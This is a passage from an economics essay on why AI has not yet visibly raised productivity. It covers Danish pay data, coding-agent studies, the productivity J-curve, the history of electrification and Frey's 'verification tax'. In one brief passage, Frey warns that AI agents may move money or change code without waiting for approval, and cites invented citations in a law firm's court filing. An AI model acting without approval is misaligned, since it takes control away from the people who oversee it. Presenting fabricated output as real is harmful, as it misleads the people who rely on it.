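They explain the gap by the human work that remains, such as deciding what to build, reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two count equally, a standard formula with that elasticity is:

output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−⅓)

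Both inputs start at 1. If the AI input rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI would raise output by no more than 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they produce a result close to the 30% rise in releases.

Part of the gap may come from measurement problems. Agents may save their work more often than people do, which would raise the number of commits without adding anything useful. Developers may also adopt new tools just before starting a busy project. Neither problem would explain why Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps on four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use.

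More code also means more to check. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster than output. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that coding agents raised project complexity by about 35% and the number of automated warnings about the code by about 18%, and that these increases remained where the gain in speed had faded. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes similar findings from other projects, including more time spent on coordination.

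Some of the extra output also comes from longer hours. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that more than 500 developers tracked by the company Multitudes merged 27.2% more packages of code, but also submitted 19.6% more changes outside normal hours. When hours rise, the gain in output per worker overstates the gain in output per hour.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

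Experiments measure AI's effect on individual tasks but not on whole jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked survey answers from about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their pay and hours. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots should matter most, including accounting, journalism, office clerical work, software development and teaching. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT.

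Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that using a chatbot had made no detectable difference to earnings or hours by December 2024, even for people who used chatbots every day or said that they had gained a lot from them. The estimates centre on zero and rule out average effects larger than 2%, which is somewhat less precise than the 1% limit in an earlier version of the paper. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not hire or dismiss people at a different rate from the others.

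Humlum and Vestergaard liken this result to Solow's paradox, but they measured pay and hours, not productivity. An employee who does 3% more work in the same hours for the same salary is more productive, yet neither measure would change. They could not measure output because the official data on company revenue ended in 2022. In the earlier version of the paper, workers reported saving an average of 3% of their time. If employers passed on only part of that gain in wages, the effect would be too small for the study to detect. The data also end before coding agents became common.

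Among AI users in the study, 85% said they had moved some of the time they saved to other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Some had new tasks because of AI, most often drafting or generating ideas with it. Reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related work, and fitting AI into the workplace made up another 26%. Chatbots also created work for people who did not use them. One in ten teachers who had never used one reported new tasks, mostly monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of AI.

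Daily chatbot use was also more common where employers supported it. Where employers encouraged chatbots and provided both tools and training, 28% of workers used them daily, compared with 7% where employers did none of these, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. As with computers in the 1990s, the benefits accompanied changes in management, though employers that are keener on chatbots may also attract workers who are keener to use them.

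Chatbot users were somewhat more likely than others to have moved to a new occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed workers, but too few moved to affect average pay.

### From a faster task to sales per employee

A large gain on a task can become a small gain for a firm even when both are measured correctly. For example, an insurer's staff might write reports 25% faster with AI. The percentages below are invented, and each row multiplies the gain left from the row above.

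| Step | Assumption | Gain left |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on each report | 25% | 25% |
| Share of the writers' week spent on reports | 20% | 5% |
| Share of staff who write reports | 40% | 2% |
| Share of saved time that goes into useful work | 75% | 1.5% |
| Share left after checking and correcting the AI's work | two-thirds | 1.0% |
| Share of the extra work that leads to sales | half | 0.5% |
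| Share of those sales not taken from rivals | half | 0.25% |

Most of the loss follows arithmetically from the top three rows. A tool that helps with a fifth of the work of two-fifths of the staff affects 8% of the firm's hours, so it could save at most 8% even if it did that work instantly. This partly explains why Danish workers reported saving 3% of their time, while experiments found much larger savings. Experimenters choose tasks that suit AI, but much of a working week goes to meetings, phone calls and other tasks that may not.

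Saved time benefits a firm only if people use it well. The Danish answers suggest that most of it goes back into work, but an hour moved from writing reports to tidying old files adds little. Checking the AI's output also takes up some of the saved time. How much varies greatly by task, since a support agent can see at a glance whether a suggested reply is sensible, while a developer may need an hour to find a subtle error in someone else's code. In METR's 2025 trial, working with AI took more time than it saved.

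Faster reports may please customers without raising sales, and some of the new customers they attract will have left another insurer. The insurer's sales per employee rise by the full 0.5%, but the country gains only half of that. The same may have happened in the app marketplaces. Developers released more apps, but the total time people spent on apps did not rise, so a successful new app probably drew users from others.

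The last row is close to the 0.29% that executives reported, but the match means little because other reasonable assumptions would give a result several times larger or smaller. If AI wrote the reports by itself and the other assumptions stayed the same, every later row would be four times as large, with gains of 2% for the insurer and 1% for the country. A firm can gain even more by redesigning the work, for example by settling simple claims without a report.

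### AI use and productivity across industries

If AI is already raising national productivity, productivity should be growing fastest in the industries that use AI most, as Stiroh found with computers. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, compared the share of firms using AI in each American industry with the industry's growth in output per hour from late 2023 to mid-2025. Productivity grew faster in industries where more firms used AI, and differences in AI use accounted for 19% of the variation in growth between industries.

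That relationship is too steep to be the effect of AI alone. An industry where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher grew about 2 points a year faster. If AI were the whole cause, firms using it would have to raise their productivity by about 20 points a year more than other firms. That is more than the customer support agents gained in total, even though they used AI for much of their work. Industries such as information services probably both adopt AI early and grow fast for other reasons. Çakır Melek and Miller note that causation may run both ways.

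To find which industries had produced the national pickup, they also compared each industry's contribution to productivity growth since 2022 with its contribution in the 2010s. On this measure, which accounts for an industry's size and earlier growth, the link with AI almost disappeared, explaining less than 3% of the variation. Manufacturing's contribution rose by more than the information industry's, although fewer manufacturers used AI. The gains were also narrow. When industries are ranked from the weakest contributor to the strongest, those making up the first 64% of the economy together added nothing to productivity growth.

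In his August 2026 article for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson similarly compared each sector's contribution to productivity growth in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. Sectors that used more AI had improved more, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retailing was the main exception, since it used little AI but improved a lot. When it was excluded, the correlation was more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance.

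Syverson is right to warn that leaving out retailing is "treading on thin statistical ice", because with so few sectors, dropping the one that fits worst will nearly always strengthen a pattern. Retailers are also among the largest contributors to the national pickup in productivity, so their gains need explaining too. If they became more productive with little AI, other sectors may have done so as well. His period also starts three years before ChatGPT, so it includes the pandemic's upheaval.

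The comparisons for AI are much weaker than Stiroh's for 1995 to 1999, but he was looking at a boom that was already four years old. In his figures for 1987 to 1995, productivity grew only about a quarter of a percentage point a year faster in IT-intensive industries than in the others. Without weighting by employment, it grew more slowly in the IT-intensive industries, at 1.18% against 1.87%. An economist who ran the same test in 1994 would have found as little sign of computers' effect on productivity as Syverson and the Kansas City economists found of AI's.

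## Theories of delay, and reasons AI may differ from computers

Productivity growth picked up in 1995, so an economist who gave up on computers in 1994 would have done so a year too early. But some technologies disappoint, and anyone who expects a similar revival from AI needs a reason to think its gains will come late. Economists have offered two reasons. Firms may have to reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive, and statisticians may miss the value of the reorganisation while it is under way.

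### Electric motors and factory design

Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that productivity gains were delayed by the need for reorganisation. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. At the end of that decade, according to David, electric motors still supplied well under 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Steam engines supplied about 80% of it around 1900, according to Devine (1983). Electric motors did not supply more than half until about the end of the First World War, and their share reached 78% in 1929.

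In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, many used them to turn separate sections of the same shafting, an arrangement called group drive. The building and the order of work stayed the same. The larger gains came with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Without shafts to support, factories could be lighter and have a single storey, and managers could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant.

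David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, show how late the gains arrived. TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Factory owners had sensible reasons to delay electrification. Their existing plants still worked, and electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. David and Wright consider a purely technological explanation of the 1920s productivity surge inadequate, so redesigned factories account for only part of it. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring, and fewer workers left.

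David also showed algebraically that a cost-saving technology raises TFP growth most after it has spread more than halfway. In a simple version of the argument, the new method needs a fraction s less input for each unit of output, and a share D of all output comes from it. Average input per unit is then 1 − sD, which gives:

TFP growth ≈ s × (yearly rise in D) ÷ (1 − sD)

If D follows the usual S-shaped curve, it rises fastest at 50%. The denominator keeps shrinking after that, so TFP growth peaks a little later. With a saving of 30%, it peaks when D is about 54%.

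### Objections to the comparison with computers

Triplett doubted that computers would follow the same course, and quoted the historian Joel Mokyr's warning that historical analogies "often mislead as much as they instruct". His main objection was that the price of computing power had fallen more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, while electricity prices had begun to fall only in the fourth decade of electric power.

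Triplett argued that prices affected the order in which people put electricity and computers to use. Electricity was expensive at first, so a mill with a working water wheel kept it. Manufacturers first used electricity for new purposes, such as running factories away from rivers, and replaced their old power sources much later. Computers quickly became cheaper, so they replaced mechanical calculators and punched-card sorters early. Businesses had therefore computerised their most valuable calculations first, and each later fall in price added uses that were worth less. As a graduate student, Triplett took his cards to the computer centre and waited for the machine, but by 1998 he had a computer on his desk that sat idle until he needed it. If he was right, waiting longer would not bring larger gains from computers.

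David replied that Triplett had exaggerated the difference in prices. He cited an estimate by Daniel Sichel that the price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993. The price of electric power fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 6.8% a year over the following decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. He added that faster processors did not speed up users' work proportionally, because operating systems had grown so large. He thought the pace of change depended less on price than on how hard it was to alter the rest of the workplace.

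He also compared how far each technology had spread. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American firms got from their equipment in 1979, 13.8% in 1990 and, by his extrapolation, a little under 38% in 1997. By this measure, computers had spread about as far through the economy in the late 1980s as electricity had through American factories at the start of the twentieth century, so Solow's complaint was premature.

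The revival after 1995 supports David's view that it was too soon to despair, and counts against Triplett's reasoning about low-value uses. But it only loosely matches what happened with electricity. David's extrapolation implies that the share was still under 30%, well short of halfway, when productivity growth picked up. The revival also faded within about ten years, whereas David and Wright see the 1920s as the start of an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. David warned that nothing about the path of a new technology is "foreordained", and that his comparison could not predict a surge.

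### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson added a measurement problem to this account. Firms that adopt a general purpose technology also make intangible investments, such as training staff and designing new processes. Statisticians count the hours people spend on this work, but usually not what they produce. In his article for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson points out that if the same employees had built an office block, statisticians would have counted the building as output.

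Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make $100,000 worth of goods a year. It takes ten of them off their normal jobs for a year to redesign its processes around AI. The next year all 100 make goods again, and the new processes raise output by 3%.

| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Goods produced (measured) | $10.0m | $9.0m | $10.3m |
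| New processes produced (unmeasured) | 0 | $1.0m | 0 |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $103,000 |
| True output per worker | $100,000 | $100,000 | $103,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% during the redesign, although the firm is producing as much as before. It then jumps by 14%, but the true gain is 3%. Plotted over time, the measured figures dip and then rise above their starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

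A second error affects TFP. The new processes cost $1 million to create and will go out of date, so owning them has an annual cost, as owning a machine does. If that cost is $300,000, it equals the whole gain in output, and true TFP has not changed. But statisticians don't know this asset exists, so they leave it out of the firm's inputs and record a 3% rise in TFP.

For a whole economy, the error depends on whether firms are doing more of this work each year. If a steady tenth of firms were always redesigning themselves, measured output would always be too low, but its growth would be right. In general:

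measured output growth ≈ true output growth − yearly rise in unmeasured investment as a share of output

Unmeasured investment in AI would have to rise by half a percent of GDP, or about $150 billion, every year to hide half a percentage point of American growth. After three years it would be about $450 billion a year, twice Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of the value of AI computing in American data centres in 2025. If that investment were all staff time, it would take a little over an hour a week from every worker in the country, which is a lot but not absurd while many people are learning to use new tools.

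The theory explains why measurement error would grow as a technology spreads, so it also avoids the timing objection that Triplett, like Baily and Gordon, raised against simpler claims of mismeasurement.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimated that counting intangible investment related to computer hardware and software would put American TFP 15.9% above its official level at the end of 2017. If the gap had built up evenly since 1973, it would have added about 0.3 points a year to TFP growth, a fifth of the slowdown. Unmeasured investment could therefore explain part of what Solow saw, but not most of it. The estimate is also uncertain because nobody records these assets, so economists have to infer their value, for example from share prices, which also rise when investors are too optimistic.

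In 2017, thirty years after Solow's remark, official TFP was still far below the adjusted level, so the later overstatement of growth had not made up for the earlier understatement. Syverson writes that measured growth can be too low for well over a decade.

### Solow's paradox applied to AI in 2017

Journalists compared AI with Solow's computers in 2026, but economists had done so by 2017. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, first circulated that year, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) wrote that transformative new technologies were visible everywhere but in the productivity statistics. Their evidence of progress was mostly machine learning that recognised images and speech. Productivity growth had slowed in the United States and in 28 of 29 other rich countries, so their statistics were closer to Solow's than those of 2026 are.

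"Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox" considers four explanations. Hopes for AI might be false, or statisticians might be missing the gains. A few firms might be capturing the gains and wasting much of them by fighting over who gets them, as in automated share trading, where one trader's profit is often another's loss. Or the gains might be real but late, because firms need time to build up the technology and make the changes that go with it. The paper favors the last explanation, partly because it allows both the optimism about AI and the weak productivity figures to be right.

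To show that slow growth need not continue, they compared each ten-year period since 1948 with the one before. Growth in one decade explained less than 1% of the variation in labour productivity growth in the next. The result is a fair warning against extrapolation, but the data cover fewer than seven separate decades, too few to rule out a moderate link. It also gives no reason to expect an acceleration, because it does not show that a slow decade makes a fast one more likely.

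Their case that AI could raise productivity rested on examples. If self-driving vehicles cut the number of American drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million, businesses could produce the same output with 120 million workers instead of 122 million. Labour productivity would rise by 1.7%, or about 0.17 points a year over ten years. Replacing 60% of call-centre workers would add about another 1%. A few such changes would show up in national statistics, but the authors did not say when to expect them.

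### Early losses in American factories

The most direct evidence of a dip comes from manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues used Census Bureau data on factories for 2017 and 2021 and found that adopting AI lowered productivity and profits at first. Older businesses had the largest losses, about a third of which came from abandoning structured methods of managing production. Among businesses that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster.

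Leaving out the businesses that closed makes the later gains look better than an adopter could have expected at the start. The data also end before ChatGPT's release, and fitting AI into a production line disrupts more work than giving office staff a chatbot. Still, the study shows that early losses have occurred in practice.

### Telling a delay from a small effect

Theories of delay are hard to test because slow productivity growth is consistent with both a delayed effect and a technology that does little. Syverson accepts this when he writes that even persistently slow growth alongside wide adoption would not show that AI had no effect. He is logically correct, but this means national productivity figures cannot refute the theory in any period that matters to a business or a government. Supporters can also extend the wait by counting from ChatGPT's release instead of from the 2017 paper.

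The executive survey is a partial test of the J-curve, which should produce losses before gains. At the firm in the example above, an executive would have seen sales per employee fall by 10%, a "large negative effect". Yet in all four countries more executives reported gains than losses, and nearly nine in ten reported neither. Some may not have attributed a small dip to AI, and others may not have reorganised their firms. But if most firms have not begun to reorganise, they are not yet on the J-curve, and the small effects need a simpler explanation.

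Following the same firms for years would give better evidence. If the delay is real, gains should grow with time since a firm adopted AI and should be largest where managers changed how people work, as Brynjolfsson and Hitt found with computers. If firms that reorganised early still have no gains after about five years, a small effect becomes a better explanation than delay. Researchers could also ask firms how much staff time goes into training and redesign. If it is only a few minutes a week, the unmeasured investment is too small to hide a large gain.

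### Faster adoption and less equipment

Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist who co-wrote the executive survey, notes that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no effect on the wider economy in their first five years. He says major technologies usually take more than ten years to have one, though many people expect generative AI to be an exception. His remarks appear in *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

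Bloom also finds that people use AI more outside work than at work, whereas computers and the internet reached workplaces before homes. Many employees therefore start a job knowing how to use AI, so their employers need to train them less. But using AI at home does not teach them how to reorganise an insurer's claims department, for example, and productivity statistics do not count the benefits of home use.

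He adds that small firms and the self-employed are adopting AI faster than large companies. This is hard to reconcile with the surveys in which small firms use AI less, unless he means mainly the very smallest businesses. If he is right, the delay could be shorter, because a new firm has no old procedures to replace. In the same article, Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum says similarly that start-ups find the change easy, while managers at large companies often have an interest in keeping the old arrangements.

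Users of AI also need little new equipment. Factory owners kept their steam engines because replacing a working plant was expensive, but an office can add an AI subscription to the computers it already has. That removes one of the two main causes of delay in David's history, but firms still have to change jobs and procedures, which was the other. The consultancy Marsh says most companies treat AI like an attachment to existing jobs. Cheap subscriptions make this easy, much as group drive let owners buy motors without rebuilding the factory.

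### Prices and who gains

Torsten Slok contrasted the low price of AI today with the monopoly prices that early computer innovators could charge. According to Rogelberg, Slok concluded that the value of AI will come from how the rest of the economy uses it, not from the product itself.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because computers also became cheaper very quickly, as Triplett's figures show. Pricing power had more effect on how the makers and buyers of computers shared the gains than on whether there were any. Slok's conclusion still matters, because makers of computers and chips produced a large part of the TFP growth of the late 1990s. Productivity could therefore rise even if most customers changed little. If competition passes AI's benefits on to its customers, productivity growth depends more on how those customers use it.

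Low prices also have the side effect Triplett described. When a page of text costs almost nothing to produce, people will have AI write many pages that nobody would have paid a person to write, so wide use is a poor guide to value.

### The cost of checking AI's work

Frey argues that AI will do less for productivity than computers did, even in the long run. Computers made it faster to calculate and to find information. Their results were as reliable as those of the methods they replaced, because a spreadsheet does not invent arithmetic and an article found online is the same as the copy in a library. AI produces the work itself, such as a legal argument or a computer program, and its mistakes can look convincing. Someone with the relevant expertise has to check it, which takes up some of the time saved. Frey calls this a "verification tax":

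time saved = time saved on the draft − extra time spent checking

For example, if AI cuts the time to write a memo from four hours to ten minutes and checking it takes an hour, the firm saves nearly three hours. If the checker has to redo the research, the firm may save nothing.

Frey's evidence fits the idea that the tax varies by task. He contrasts the customer support agents, who could easily judge a suggested reply, with the experienced developers whom AI slowed in METR's 2025 trial. He also cites the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed a court motion containing invented citations that the opposing lawyers discovered. He expects mistakes to do more damage as AI agents move money or change code without waiting for approval, and warns that firms which hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts will later lack experts to do the checking.

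Parts of this argument have good replies. Firms already check what people write, so only the additional checking counts as a cost of AI. Many results are also much easier to check than to produce. A programmer can run tests on new code, and an accountant can see whether the totals agree. The developer trial was out of date by the time Frey wrote in May 2026.

Computers also ran into human bottlenecks. Triplett cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that companies abandoned 42% of their information technology projects before completion, and he thought that the time spent learning new software cost far more than the software itself. David described how a simple business letter came to involve style sheets, file servers and backup copies. Offices had to manage these problems even though the computers calculated correctly.

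Still, the gap Demirer and colleagues found between code written and software released supports Frey's central point, as do the new reviewing tasks in Danish workplaces. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but people may find the remaining ones harder to spot. The size of the tax depends on whether firms can automate the checking too, or learn which work is safe to leave unchecked. Frey thinks this will require audit trails and clear professional standards, which take longer to develop than new models.

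### Models that change within months

AI models improve within months, whereas the electric motors that manufacturers installed in the 1920s did much the same job for years. This rapid improvement makes a survey of the past hard to interpret. For most of the three years the survey covered, firms could use only chatbots and early assistants, which were much weaker than the agents that arrived towards the end. A firm that began using capable agents in autumn 2025 would have seen hardly any effect on its sales by the time it answered.

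The survey is therefore mainly evidence about older systems, and a poor basis for predicting the effects of current ones. But if models keep improving, the same objection will apply to every later survey, so it cannot be a reason to dismiss small effects indefinitely. If the older systems were as useful as their makers believed, the gains from them should also have had time to appear by now.

Rapid improvement in AI could shorten the delay or lengthen it. Agents can write some of the software that connects them to a firm's records, which once took a team of programmers. But a company that designed its procedures around a chatbot in 2024 may have to redesign them for agents in 2026, and a cautious manager may wait for the next model. David saw the same problem with personal computers, where constant innovation kept offices from settling into efficient routines.
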